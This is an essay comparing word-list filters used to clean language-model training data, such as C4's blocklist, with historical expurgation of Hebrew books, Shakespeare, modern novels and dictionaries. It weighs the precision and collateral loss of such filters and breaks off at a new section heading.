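# Expurgated Books and Word-List Filtering of AI Training Data

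## What is a word-list filter, and how does it resemble expurgation?

A word-list filter removes a piece of text from a collection if the text contains a word on a list, regardless of how the word is used. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these filters to clean the text that models learn from. Expurgation is an older practice in which an editor cuts or replaces the objectionable passages of a work and publishes the rest. In both cases, someone decides that certain words are harmful and removes them before they reach a reader or a model, usually along with some harmless text. Historians have documented such losses in books, dictionaries and libraries over several centuries, but researchers have measured them in language models only in the last few years.

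### What the filter does to a page

A language model learns by predicting the next word across a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text copied mostly from the web. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*, and even their corpus contained 409,935,485 documents. A person reading one document a minute without stopping would need about 780 years to finish, so developers leave nearly all decisions about individual documents to software.

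People filter training data for different reasons. Usually they want a model to produce less hateful, sexual or abusive text, so they train it on less of it. O'Brien and colleagues wanted, for security reasons, a model without the biological knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed discussion of artificial intelligence to test whether training a model on stories about misbehaving machines makes it misbehave.

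*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) sorts the filtering strategies in 55 technical reports on English-language models into eight kinds. Some developers take text only from sources they already trust, or block whole websites by address. Others use a classifier filter, a trained model that scores each text as a whole and removes it if the score is above or below a threshold. A word list is cruder but takes much less computation, since a computer only has to look up strings of letters.

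A word-list filter can remove a hospital leaflet that gives advice on sex after a heart attack. A program downloads the page, reduces it to plain text and compares the words with a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that trigger removal. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a public web corpus from 2019, excluded every page that contained any word on its blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) reports that "sex" was on that list. The rule would exclude the whole leaflet, including its heart advice, so models trained on C4 would not learn from it.

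Some later developers have kept the one-word rule. The maker of a Dutch model, described in *Fietje* (2024), dropped every document containing even one listed word, but acknowledged that the list included ambiguous words such as "zak", which can be an insult but is also the ordinary Dutch word for a bag. Others have loosened the rule. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents a German model for mobile phones, uses the German and English versions of the list behind C4, but removes a text only when the proportion of profane words passes a limit, so one stray swear word is not enough. O'Brien and colleagues required at least two listed terms. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) matches its bad-word lists against a page's web address, before any step that examines the text. All of these designs remove the whole document when the rule is met.

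### Precision, recall and collateral loss

Precision and recall measure how well such a rule works. Precision is the fraction of removed texts that were of the unwanted kind. Recall is the fraction of unwanted texts that the rule removed. Collateral loss is the removed text that was not of the unwanted kind.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 web pages, of which 40 are pornographic, and wants to remove only those 40. The filter marks 100 pages. Of these, 36 are pornographic, and the other 64 are health advice, court reports, and a few pages about novels. Precision is 36 out of 100, or 36%. Recall is 36 out of 40, or 90%. The collateral loss is 64 pages, about 7% of the 960 that the developer meant to keep. The flag rate, the share of all pages that the filter marks, is 10%, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the filter marked the right pages.

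Precision also depends on how common the unwanted text is. If 400 of 1,000 pages are pornographic and the same filter errs at the same rates as before, it marks 360 pages correctly and 40 wrongly, so its precision rises to 90% with no change to the word list. Unwanted text of any one kind is usually a small part of the web, so a list that has acceptable precision on a test set can have much lower precision on a real corpus.

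O'Brien and colleagues published enough numbers to see this happen. Their blocklist held 6,178 technical terms from biology. On a test set drawn from research papers it had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%, and precision fell to 44% once they added ordinary web documents to the test. Even that second figure is probably flattering, because more than a third of the documents in the test were on the unwanted topic. The researchers also had a language model judge roughly 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had already flagged, and by their counts it put only about 8,500 of them, some 11%, in the unwanted category. The judge was itself a model and will have made mistakes. Still, if it was anywhere near right, about eight in nine of the web documents that the list caught were collateral loss. (This was a list of scientific terms. A list of obscenities could do better or worse.)

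Low precision can be a deliberate choice. Tice and colleagues wanted to remove almost everything about dangerous machines, so they built a blocklist that caught all 230 of their labelled examples and accepted that it would catch much else. It flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. A document could be removed just for containing "transformer", which names both the design behind most language models and a piece of electrical equipment. Tice and colleagues call the approach "likely unsuitable for production training runs" and defend it only as a way to run a clean experiment. That seems fair, since someone who fears missing one document more than losing a thousand will accept low precision to get high recall. But a developer who reuses such a list may not notice how much harmless text it removes.

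An average can also hide large differences. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) used a classifier to sort security incidents into categories, and precision ranged from 93% in the best category to 13% in the worst. A word list may likewise be accurate for one kind of writing and very inaccurate for another.

### Expurgation, censorship and library removal

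The classicists Harrison and Stray, in *Expurgating the Classics* (2012), define expurgation as "the deliberate removal (purging) of offensive matter from texts". Editors of Greek and Latin authors also expurgated by substituting milder words, leaving awkward lines untranslated, or moving them to the back of the book. The verb "bowdlerise" means much the same and comes from Thomas Bowdler, who with his sister Henrietta produced the *Family Shakespeare*, an edition of the plays for reading aloud at home. World Wide Words, a website on the history of English, dates the verb's first recorded use to 1836.

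Noel Perrin, a professor of English, distinguished expurgation, or bowdlerism, from censorship in *Dr. Bowdler's Legacy* (1969), his history of expurgated books in England and America. A government usually imposes censorship, whereas bowdlerism is "a voluntary act", a phrase from the book's opening pages quoted in Whiki's reading notes, *Perrin 1969*. The historian Robert Darnton also links censorship to government. He writes that it is "essentially political; it is wielded by the state", in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Censor As Literary Critic* (2014).

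Voluntary expurgation is hard to separate cleanly from censorship. A contributor to Harrison and Stray's volume argues that a British school edition of the Roman poet Martial, published in 1884, could not have appeared without some cutting, so its editors were only partly acting by choice. Two former East German officials told Darnton that most censorship there took place in writers' heads, before any official saw a page. Librarians also use the word "censorship" far more broadly than Perrin did. In the American Library Association's *Intellectual Freedom and Censorship Q & A*, the authority restricting access may be a person, a group or a business. In June 2025 the association renamed its 1973 policy on expurgation *Censorship by Altering Library Resources*. The policy's examples include blacking out words, gluing pages together, and publishing a version with changed language without the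 creator's approval, which Shakespeare could not have given for editions expurgated after his death.

Perrin's distinction is still more useful here because it separates a ban that the law enforces from a private editor's choice about one edition. The word-list filters described above are voluntary. Stranisci and Hardmeier trace the spread of harm filters to criticism from other researchers and mention no legal order. If a government required a particular blocklist, that would be censorship in Perrin's sense too.

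Library removals include the routine discarding of books, which librarians call weeding. Accuracy, age, use and budget are all accepted reasons for it. The American Library Association's *Evaluating Library Collections* (1973) objects only when controversy is the sole reason. The association's *Challenge Support* defines a challenge as an attempt to have material removed or restricted because a person or group objects to it, and a banning as the removal itself.

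Selection and censorship can both keep a book off the shelf, but the librarian Lester Asheim distinguished them in *Not Censorship But Selection* by what the person choosing looks for. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book and lets its strengths outweigh minor faults, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it and stops at the first one. By that test, a filter that rejects a page over one word works the way a censor does, however good the motives of the people who run it, because it ignores everything else on the page. Developers could fairly reply that neither a corpus nor a library can hold everything, and that the page stays on the web for anyone who wants it. Asheim accepted that space is limited but still thought the manner of choosing mattered.

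### Four points of comparison

People who expurgated books nearly always said they were protecting someone else, usually the young or the lower classes, as Time noted in its review of Perrin. They chose their cuts for the edition they were preparing, whereas the blocklist used for C4 was made for a different purpose. Dodge and colleagues report that it was compiled to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A needless entry there removes one suggestion, but in a corpus filter it removes every page on which the word occurs.

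The unit of removal, which may be a word, a passage, a page or a whole work, matters at least as much. Hunter (1969), in a review of *Dr. Bowdler's Legacy*, describes bowdlerism as a compromise. Some Victorians would happily have been rid of the older novels altogether, and a trimmed edition was the best they could get. Readers could still read the book without the offending lines. A filter that discards the whole page removes the inoffensive text too, and the same rule would have left the Bowdlers very little Shakespeare to publish.

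Word-list filters also use less context than a human censor can. The censors Darnton describes included authors, scholars and critics, who caught hidden meanings and argued with one another over how to read a passage. Many other human judges were less careful, and Asheim complained of cases in which "four letters have outweighed five hundred pages". But a person can at least read the sentence around the word. A simple word match ignores that sentence, and a rule that counts matches or looks for pairs of terms uses only a little of the context.

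The last point of comparison is whether anyone can recover the removed text. A 1685 edition of the Roman poet Catullus gathered the obscene lines at the end of the volume, with notes, where schoolboys could read them unless someone had cut out the pages. The makers of C4 released the corpus both with and without its filtering, so researchers can audit it. Such openness has become rare, and Stranisci and Hardmeier find that most developers now disclose neither their filtering scripts nor the results. Some methods also hide the removal. Tice and colleagues replaced removed documents with repeats of retained ones, so the corpus kept its size. A model cannot look up the removed text during training, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it along with the question.

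| Case | Who decides, and why | What goes | Does anyone weigh the context? | Can the text come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expurgated play | An editor, to suit families or schools | Words, speeches, sometimes scenes | Yes, well or badly | Yes, from a full edition |
| Dictionary without certain words | A lexicographer or publisher, for decency or sales | The entry | The word in general, not each use of it | Partly: people go on using the word, but its definition must come from elsewhere |
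| Withdrawn library book | A librarian, board or official, often after a complaint | The whole book | Sometimes; a complaint may rest on one passage | Yes, if another library or a shop is within reach |
| Web page under C4's rule | The corpus builders, with a list made for search suggestions | The whole page | No | Yes, from the unfiltered release, but a model trained on the filtered one never sees it |

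Historical cases can show how losses arise, for instance when someone puts an old list to a new use or judges a work by one word in it. Finding out how large the losses are in a corpus of several hundred million pages requires counting the harmless pages that contain a listed word, because the cuts in a play or the gaps in a dictionary don't show how common those pages are.

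## What did expurgated editions remove, and what did their readers lose?

Expurgators have cut insults to the Church, sexual jokes, oaths, racial slurs and unkind remarks about people's bodies. Readers lost those words and often the sense of the lines around them, since a reply or a joke depends on what comes before it. Some readers knew that an editor had changed the text and could look for a fuller one, while others took the editor's words for the author's.

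### A manual for correcting Hebrew books

The closest ancestor of a blocklist is a manual for correcting Hebrew books, which a Catholic censor finished in Mantua, Italy, in 1596. Church authorities had burned the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, in Rome in 1553. In 1564 a new papal list of forbidden books allowed Jews to use it again if printers left out the name "Talmud" and every insult to Christianity. Jews could keep most other Hebrew books once a censor had corrected them. *A multi-dimensional ontology-based analysis of the Censorship of Hebrew Manuscripts* (Prebor, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Miller, 2020) describes this arrangement as a concession. Italian Jews lobbied popes and Church leaders for it because the alternative was to lose virtually all their books.

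Domenico Gerosolomitano, who wrote the manual, had grown up with the books he corrected. According to the Posen Library's *Domenico Gerosolomitano*, he was born Samuel Vivas, studied in Safed, served the Ottoman sultan as a physician, and converted to Christianity in Italy in 1593. Most of the Church's censors of Hebrew books were also converts.

The manual, *Sefer ha-Ziqquq* or "Book of Expurgation", consists mainly of a list of several hundred Hebrew works with the passages to correct in each. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Censorship of Hebrew Books*, an anonymous friar began it in 1594 and another censor was still enlarging it in 1626. One manuscript, described in the British Library's *Sefer ha-ziḳuḳ*, has an alphabetical index of titles, so a censor could look up a book and go straight to the passages to correct.

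Twenty general rules covered anything not on the list. In *Sefer ha-zikuk (The Book of Expurgation)*, Gerosolomitano told censors to replace some words, erase others, and sometimes erase the whole passage.

| What the censor finds | What he should do | When he may leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Gentile" or "foreign man", where the context is shameful | Replace it with *akum* | In a Jewish law about, say, the Sabbath or forbidden food, if the passage does not mention idolatry |
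| "Heretic" | Erase it | Never |
| "Apostate" | Replace it with *akum*, or erase it if the sense is derogatory | Never |
| "The uncircumcised state is repulsive" | Change "is" to "was" | If it already refers to the past |
| The name of a priest, bishop, duke or pope | Erase it | If the person clearly lived before Christ |
| A statement that God grieves over the loss of Israel | Erase it | Never |

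*Akum* is a Hebrew acronym for "worshippers of stars and constellations". A censor who replaced "gentile" with it turned a possible insult to Christians into an insult to ancient pagans. On the Main Line's *The controversial acronym "akum"* (2011) notes that the term is absent from early manuscripts and early printed editions, and concludes that Christian censors invented it.

Where a passage about "the nations" plainly meant the nations of his own day, Gerosolomitano told censors to erase all of it, because substituting *akum* would call living Christians star-worshippers. Most of his rules depend on context, and he warned that "much study is required". One of the few exceptions is his rule for "heretic", which works like a word-list filter except that it removes only the word.

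### What the censors did with it

In practice, expurgation was cruder than the rules required. Officials of the Inquisition, the Church's court for heresy, collected books from Jewish owners. A reviser inked out the offending words, signed the last page and charged the owner for the work. According to a note probably written in 1612, Gerosolomitano had expurgated 29,011 books and manuscripts by then. The Jewish Encyclopedia reproduces the note with one figure corrected. If he started in the year of his conversion, he averaged about four a day for 19 years. Nobody could read that fast, so he must have relied on lists, or on a corrected copy used as a pattern for others of the same edition. The encyclopedia describes both methods.

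From the end of the sixteenth century, a reviser who objected to much of a page often cut or tore out the whole leaf, because this was quicker than striking out each phrase. Most Italian copies of the early editions of Joseph Albo's *Ikkarim*, a work of Jewish philosophy, are missing several leaves for this reason.

Some censors also struck out harmless words because they looked like forbidden ones. In 1575 one deleted the Hebrew word *talmud* from a prayer, where it simply means "knowledge". Another found a remark about a man who bathes while holding an insect, took it for a comment on baptism, and deleted that. Several struck out the names of two medieval Jewish commentators, Mashiaḥ and Jeshua, apparently thinking that they meant the Messiah and Jesus. This was collateral loss too, and it came from people who could read the rest of the sentence. (The encyclopedia vouches for these examples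 but warns that other famous blunders are fictitious, so amusing stories about censors of Hebrew need checking.)

Censors also differed in how much they crossed out. One would mark a book heavily and another would hardly touch a second copy of it. Most censors were poor and the books' owners paid them, so bribery was common. In the catalogue of Hebrew manuscripts at the National Library of Israel, Prebor and colleagues found 2,408 manuscripts, or groups of manuscripts bound together, that censors in Italy had examined between 1550 and 1775. The censors made 3,850 separate examinations, and 41% of the manuscripts were examined more than once. A volume now in Paris has the signatures of four men, dated 1599, 1623, 1626 and 1640.

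Corrected books were examined again because the Church never formally endorsed the corrected texts, its rules grew stricter, and inquisitors distrusted both earlier revisers and the books' owners. They had some reason to distrust the owners, who knew what had been deleted and risked fines and prison to write passages back in the margins or remove the censors' ink with chemicals.

The effect on new writing is harder to judge. Prebor and colleagues found that scribes in Italy produced relatively few Hebrew manuscripts between 1589 and 1629, the busiest years of censorship, and suggest a connection. But output had also fallen from about 1475, long before the censors began, and they attribute that fall to the printing press. Printing could also explain part of the later fall.

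### The Basel Talmud of 1578–81

Readers of expurgated printed editions were worse off, because these had no ink marks to show where a censor had worked. The most important case is the Talmud that Ambrosius Froben printed in Basel. It came out more than a decade before Gerosolomitano's manual, so nobody can have used the manual to prepare it. Zilberberg's *Woe Is Unto Whom?* cites the scholar A. M. Habermann for the view that the manual drew on the standards applied at Basel.

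*Die frühneuzeitlichen Talmudausgaben im Bestand des Jüdischen Museums der Schweiz* (Langenegger, 2023), a study of early Talmud editions in a Swiss museum, reconstructs how the project came about. Simon Günzburg, a Jewish scribe from Frankfurt, contracted with Froben in April 1578 for 1,100 copies. The partners wanted to sell in Catholic lands, so they sought approval from Church censors in Italy. They also asked the rabbis of Mantua, who agreed because copies of the Talmud had become very scarce after the burnings and the cuts did not touch passages of religious law. These reasons are the strongest defence of the edition, and the rabbis who gave them stood to lose by it.

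Marco Marino, the main censor, went through an earlier Venetian printing and removed or changed many words and passages. The Church forbade one entire tractate, *Avodah Zarah*, which deals with idolatry. A printer in Kraków issued that tractate separately in 1580 so that owners could add it to their sets. Marino also inserted Christian doctrine into the book, which Langenegger considers unique in the history of censorship. To the Talmud's statement that the wicked suffer in hell for twelve months, he added that the truly wicked and idolaters suffer for ever. Next to a ruling that a person may keep single coins found in a synagogue, he added that Christians must announce whatever they find. Such additions occur mainly in the volumes printed first, and Jewish objections probably ended them.

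The additions did little lasting harm because later printers could spot them and remove most of them. Changes within the text were much harder to see. Zilberberg gives an example from the third page of *Berakhot*, the opening tractate. In the manuscripts, God roars like a lion three times a night and cries woe to himself for having destroyed his house, burned his temple and exiled his people. The Basel text changes a few words so that he cries woe to the children whose sins made him destroy it, which turns his grief into an accusation against the mourners.

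Zilberberg thinks the censor objected because Catholic teaching held that God had made a new covenant to replace the one with the Jews, and a God who regretted the exile would contradict that teaching. This explanation fits Gerosolomitano's later rule against passages in which God grieves for Israel. It is still a guess, as Zilberberg concedes, because the censors left no notes and let a very similar passage through elsewhere.

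Printers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries kept to a text that had already satisfied the censors, and the altered line passed into the Vilna edition of the 1880s, which became the standard. A modern English edition has a note explaining what the line may be meant to teach, without indicating that a censor wrote it. The Hebrew edition from the same series, however, gives the original in a footnote.

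On the Main Line describes a similar case from the tractate *Shabbat*. A "Sadducee" sees the scholar Rava study so intently that he injures his own hand, and scolds him for belonging to a rash people. But the Sadducees were Jews themselves, so it is odd for one to speak of the Jews as another people. As far as historians know, they had also died out well before Rava's time. The older reading is *min*, a word for a heretic or sectarian who need not have been Jewish, which removes the difficulty. The blogger once heard a rabbi use the censored version to teach that heretics stray so far they no longer count themselves as Jews. The rabbi was shown the older reading, but taught the same lesson again a few weeks later.

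Even *akum* caused new offence. Hostile readers took the letters to stand for "worshippers of Christ and Mary", and in 1712 the elderly printer Shabbetai Bass faced charges in Prague partly because a prayer book he had issued contained the word. The court cleared him, and one point in his favour was that an officially approved Talmud used it too. Later editions also used the term where it made no sense. In one passage, a rabbi recommends that Jews in the land of Israel speak either Hebrew or Greek, but a Warsaw edition of 1864 replaces "Greek" with "the *akum* language".

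Langenegger notes that a Christian scholar had published a list of the censored passages by 1742, but that the whole text was not restored until about 1900. She also notes that the Basel printers corrected several hundred wrong biblical references and added an index, which made the edition more useful to readers even though the censorship misled them.

### Did expurgation save the books?

In *The Censor, the Editor, and the Text*, the historian Amnon Raz-Krakotzkin objects to treating expurgation purely as loss. He argues that it gave Jews explicit permission to print and own most of their literature, and so officially recognized much of Jewish religious life. He points out that the years of censorship were also very productive. The *Shulhan Arukh*, the code of Jewish law that soon became authoritative, first appeared in 1565. He does not claim that censorship caused this productivity, and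 he calls every encounter with a censor violent and unequal.

He also questions the idea of an intact original. Any editor preparing a manuscript work for print had to choose one reading and discard the others, so text was lost even without a censor. He thinks comparing a censored page with an uncensored one is not enough to measure the damage, and that a historian should also ask what readers could still make of each.

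Most of this argument is persuasive if the alternative was burning, since an inked-over book is better than a destroyed one. Langenegger describes a single bonfire in Venice in 1568 that burned 2,400 Hebrew books. But expurgation was still a loss compared with leaving the books alone, and the permission it secured was unreliable. Officials could seize a certified book again, and in 1596 the Church banned the Talmud outright despite the expurgation at Basel. The point about editors seems weaker. An editor who chooses between two manuscript readings is trying to print what the author wrote, whereas Marino inserted what he thought the author should have believed.

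### The indexes as a shopping list

The Church applied the same method to Christian books. An expurgatory index listed works that Catholics could read after correction and set out the corrections, whereas an ordinary index of prohibited books listed works they could not read at all. The first large expurgatory index appeared in Antwerp in 1571, on the orders of the Duke of Alba, who governed the Netherlands for Spain. In Rome, the papal official Giovanni Maria Guanzelli published the first volume of another in 1607, but no second volume followed.

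Some of the corrections concerned people more than ideas. The University of Michigan Library owns a 1587 handbook for Christian scholars learning to read Hebrew and other Oriental languages. Someone followed the Inquisition's recommendations and carefully crossed out the names of well-known Protestant scholars in it. The grammar lessons remained, but students could no longer see whose work they drew on.

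The Antwerp index was meant only for censors, but Protestants obtained a copy and reprinted it. Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, was a committed Protestant who suspected Catholic editors of corrupting old texts. When such a list marked a passage for removal, he took that as a reason to own the book, preferably in an early edition. In 1627 he published a general index of books that Catholic authorities had banned or marked for correction, expressly for the Bodleian's use.

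James could do this because the lists were exact and had become public. A reader with the list of cuts can find the missing text, or at least learn that it existed. Gerosolomitano's manual was no such help to ordinary readers because it circulated only in handwritten copies. Four of these survive according to Bridwell Library's *Hebrew expurgations*, or five according to the Jewish Encyclopedia.

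### The two Family Shakespeares

The Bowdlers worked without a word list. Henrietta Bowdler prepared the first *Family Shakespeare*, which appeared anonymously in Bath in 1807. She cut about a tenth of the text of its 20 plays, some of it because it was indecent or irreverent and some because she thought it dull. Perrin suggested that she left her name off because an unmarried gentlewoman could hardly admit to understanding the lines she had removed.

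Her brother Thomas put his own name on the 1818 edition. He included all 36 plays of the First Folio, the collected edition of 1623, and restored many passages that his sister had cut for dullness, so his readers got considerably more Shakespeare than hers. Her 1807 edition, for instance, left out *Romeo and Juliet* entirely, while his included it with words and speeches removed.

An exchange in the second act of *Romeo and Juliet* shows what a very small change can do. Juliet's Nurse comes looking for Romeo and meets his friend Mercutio. She wishes the gentlemen good morning, he wishes her good evening, and she asks whether it is so late. In Shakespeare's text Mercutio answers that "the bawdy hand of the dial is now upon the prick of noon". A prick was a mark on a clock face, and the word also had its present slang meaning. The Nurse replies, "Out upon you! what a man are you!" Romeo apologises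 for his friend as a man whom God made "for himself to mar".

In Thomas Bowdler's version, Mercutio says "the hand of the dial is now upon the point of noon". The time of day is the same, and a reader who knew only this line would notice nothing wrong with it. But the Nurse's outraged answer no longer has a cause, because Mercutio has only told her the time. A reader could reasonably conclude that she is a foolish old woman who takes offence at nothing, when in Shakespeare's text a young man has made an obscene joke to her face in front of his friends.

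The change also casts doubt on the claim on Bowdler's title page that he had added nothing to the original. He did tell readers that he had omitted words which "cannot with propriety be read aloud in a family". Buyers knew the book was expurgated, but they couldn't tell from the title page which lines were missing.

Bowdler edited Shakespeare for families who read aloud together in the evening, with children and servants in the room. He recalled that his own father had read Shakespeare to the household and skipped the awkward parts so smoothly that the children never suspected. Few parents could do that at sight, so in many homes the realistic alternative to an expurgated edition was no Shakespeare at all. The poet Swinburne, himself notorious for indecent verse, later wrote that nobody had served Shakespeare better than the man who made it possible to give the plays to intelligent children.

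Bowdler also recognised that he could not make *Othello* fit for family reading without destroying it, because the whole plot depends on a false charge of adultery. He printed it with fewer cuts than he would have liked and advised readers to move it "from the parlour to the cabinet". He had to consider the play as a whole to reach that judgement, and could not have reached it from a list of words.

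Thomas Bulfinch, better known for his books on mythology, and his brother Stephen changed Lady Macbeth's "Out, damned spot!" to "Out, crimson spot!" in their 1865 American edition, *Shakespeare Adapted for Reading Classes and for the Family Circle*. Many people attribute the change to Bowdler, but he left the line alone. "Crimson" still makes sense as a description of blood, but readers lost a word that also conveyed Lady Macbeth's fear of damnation.

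### Three modern cases

Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451* describes a future in which firemen burn books. In 1967 its publisher, Ballantine Books, released an expurgated edition for high schools with changes to about 75 passages. The editors removed "hell", "damn" and "abortion", and changed a drunk man into a sick one. They did this because teachers and school boards often refused a novel over a few swear words, and a class that read a slightly milder version would still meet nearly all of Bradbury's argument.

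That is a reasonable case for the school edition alone. But Ballantine told neither its readers nor Bradbury about the changes. At first it kept selling the full text to adults. In 1973, six years after the cuts, it began printing only the school version, and for about six years everyone who bought a new Ballantine paperback got the expurgated novel without knowing it. The serious loss came from that decision, which gave all readers a text made for schools. Bradbury found out about the cuts when students wrote to him. He demanded the original text back, and Ballantine restored it and printed his angry account of the affair as an afterword.

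The editor of the 2011 *Huckleberry Finn* was much more open. Alan Gribben, a Mark Twain scholar at Auburn University at Montgomery in Alabama, replaced the novel's racial slur with "slave" throughout. Newspapers reported 219 instances. He put his name on the edition, which NewSouth Books published together with *Tom Sawyer*, and explained the change in his introduction.

Gribben still recommended the original to scholars and to anyone who preferred it. But schoolteachers had told him that they wanted to teach the novel and no longer could, because of how it affected pupils, especially Black pupils, to hear the racial slur read aloud in class hundreds of times. When he substituted "slave" in public readings, he found that audiences relaxed and listened to the story. If he was right about those classrooms, they would not have taught the novel otherwise, and pupils who read his edition gained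 almost all of it.

Even so, replacing the slur with "slave" loses more than replacing an oath with a milder one. "Slave" names a legal condition, whereas the slur expresses contempt for a race, and white characters in the novel apply it to free people as well. Huck's father rants about a free Black professor from Ohio who speaks several languages and can vote at home. He is enraged that such a man can exist, and calling the professor a slave would be false. Huck's own use of the slur shows how he has learned to think. Readers need that evidence to see how far he has to come before he decides to help Jim escape, and a uniform substitution removes it.

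The edits to Roald Dahl's children's books followed no single rule of this kind. In February 2023 the *Daily Telegraph* compared new Puffin printings with older ones and found hundreds of changes. Augustus Gloop, the greedy boy in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, became "enormous" instead of "fat". The heroine of *Matilda*, who travels the world through books, went to California with John Steinbeck instead of to India with Rudyard Kipling. In *The Witches*, where the witches wear wigs to hide their baldness, the editors added a sentence saying that women may wear wigs for many reasons and that there is nothing wrong with it.

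Puffin and the Roald Dahl Story Company, which manages the author's rights, said they wanted all children to be able to keep enjoying the books, and called the changes small and carefully considered. This argument is stronger for Dahl than for a novelist whom adults read, because a child of seven usually reads alone, without an introduction or a teacher, and may well be the fat child in the class. Dahl had also responded to criticism himself in the early 1970s by rewriting the Oompa-Loompas, the factory workers in *Charlie*, who were African pygmies in the first version. But he died in 1990, so he could not approve Puffin's changes.

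Few of the 2023 edits make a passage hard to follow. Readers mostly lost harshness, which is a large part of why children like Dahl, and the assurance that the words were his. The publisher stated in small print on the copyright page, where few children or parents would look, that it regularly reviewed the language of the books. It did not say which words had changed, and the public learned that from the newspaper's comparison. After a week of protest, Penguin, Puffin's parent company, announced that it would also keep the older texts in print.

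## What happened when dictionaries left words out?

When lexicographers left obscene words out of dictionaries, people went on using the words. What readers lost was a reliable account of what they meant, how old they were and how much offence they gave. Dictionaries are a special case because their editors mention words rather than use them. To use a word is to say something with it, and to mention it is to quote or discuss the word itself. A man who swears at a waiter uses an obscenity. An editor who records that the same word is vulgar and about 500 years old only mentions it, and insults nobody. (A word-list filter treats the two alike.)

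Children learn forbidden words from other people, whether or not a dictionary defines them, because most taboos are only partial. The American linguist Allen Walker Read pointed out in *The Particularization of "You Know What"* that a complete taboo ought to eliminate itself, since a word that nobody ever spoke should die out in a generation.

### Two obscenities and the Oxford English Dictionary

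The words lexicographers have most often left out are "fuck" and "cunt". Nathan Bailey, whose dictionaries sold widely in the early eighteenth century, defined most of the common four-letter words, including "fuck", but left out "masturbation". Samuel Johnson omitted both "fuck" and "cunt" from his dictionary of 1755. In a well-known anecdote, some ladies praised him for this, and he asked whether they had been looking for the words. John Ash's less famous dictionary of 1775 included both.

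James Murray and his co-editors issued the first edition of the *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED) in parts between 1884 and 1928. It ought to have included both. Richard Chenevix Trench had told the London Philological Society in 1857 that an ideal dictionary would contain every word in the literature of its language. But Parliament passed the first Obscene Publications Act that same year. The Murray Scriptorium's *Defining obscenity* uses Murray's letters to show how he and his advisers dealt with the conflict.

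Printing obscene words was legally dangerous. John Farmer was compiling a dictionary of slang for private circulation when his printers refused to set certain words beginning with C and F. He sued them for breach of contract in 1891 and lost, because the court held that nobody was obliged to print an obscene book. When the part of the OED that should have contained "cunt" appeared in 1893, the *National Observer* complained that the "bad words" were missing. Its editor had to admit to Murray that the newspaper did not dare to print the word either.

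In 1890 Robinson Ellis sent Murray his own opinion and those of three other Oxford academics. All four wanted "cunt" in the dictionary, and one was "rather against" including "cock". Murray and his co-editors printed "cock" and left out "cunt". Since the same law applied to both words, fear of prosecution doesn't fully explain the choice, and the editors must also have relied on their own sense of which word was worse.

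Murray's dictionary also left out "condom". James Dixon, a surgeon who advised Murray, thought "cunt" deserved a short definition because "the thing itself is not obscene". But he considered contraception an obscene subject, and expected "condom" to be "too utterly obscene for the Dictionary". Read later called these two kinds of objection a taboo of word and a taboo of concept. Omitting "condom" probably harmed readers more, because nearly every adult already knew the obscenities, while someone who came across "condom" in print might have needed to look it up.

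Uchida (2019), in *The Treatment of Vulgar Words in Major English Dictionaries (3)*, lists many omissions besides these three words, including "bullshit" and the figurative senses of "bitch" and "prick". The editors of the OED's 1933 supplement included "homosexual" but not the sexual sense of "lesbian", according to *Sex and gender*, part of Examining the OED, a research website on the dictionary's history.

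### Read's article and Burchfield's Supplement

Two linguists took up the subject in 1934. Alan Ross, reviewing the new supplement, blamed the missing words on "Victorian prudishness". Read published "An Obscenity Symbol" in the journal *American Speech*, a fifteen-page article about the word "fuck" in which he never printed it. He wrote for readers who already knew which word he meant, though he was not squeamish about the subject. In a talk 35 years later, published as *The Geolinguistics of Verbal Taboo*, Read returned to the article and argued that obscenity comes from the taboo, which people absorb in childhood, so someone without the taboo would find nothing obscene.

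American lexicographers were as cautious as British ones. Philip Gove's *Webster's Third New International Dictionary* (1961) contained every major expletive except "fuck", as The American Scholar's *Philip Gove and "Our Word"* recounts. In Britain the law relaxed after 1960, when a jury acquitted Penguin Books of obscenity for publishing D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. In 1965 Penguin published the first modern general dictionary with an entry for the verb. The OED's current entry for the word gives this history, and the blog Language Hat quotes it.

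Robert Burchfield finally put both words into the OED in 1972, in the first volume of a four-volume Supplement. According to Examining the OED's *Second Supplement (1972-86)*, he took up Ross's complaint about "Victorian prudishness" and was proud to be the first OED editor to include the words. Time's *Gazoomphing Gyver* quotes him as saying "We did not hold back" and describes the much-publicised decision as one of the great cultural anticlimaxes of modern times.

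By then "cunt" had been missing for 79 years. Readers lost more than two definitions, because OED editors illustrate each sense of a word with dated quotations. Readers can use these to see roughly when the word arose, who wrote it and whether it was always rude. Murray had such quotations in his files and lent Farmer some, but Farmer could publish his dictionary only privately.

The earliest quotation in the current entry for "fuck" dates from about 1500. It comes from a line in mixed Latin and English, which says that certain men are not in heaven because of what they do with the wives of Ely. The writer hid the offending words in a cipher, replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. The word was evidently too rude to write openly even then, but readers of Murray's dictionary could not have learned this because it left the word out.

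Later editors could recover much of what was lost because the old books survived. Burchfield had nearly 100 people reading for him, and one of them, the book reviewer Marghanita Laski, supplied more than 100,000 examples of usage. But the law that discouraged Murray also discouraged other authors and printers, so ordinary Victorian speech probably left less evidence of these words than of polite ones.

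Sarah Ogilvie, a former OED editor, later found that Burchfield had also deleted entries from the earlier supplement, many of them for words borrowed from other languages. She wrote that this went against all OED policy before and since, in a passage quoted in the Star Tribune's *Dictionary dust-up*. Readers had complained about the missing obscenities from the start because they knew those words existed. The deleted loanwords were much less familiar, so the public learned of their removal only decades later, after a specialist compared the editions.

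### Why slurs are a harder case

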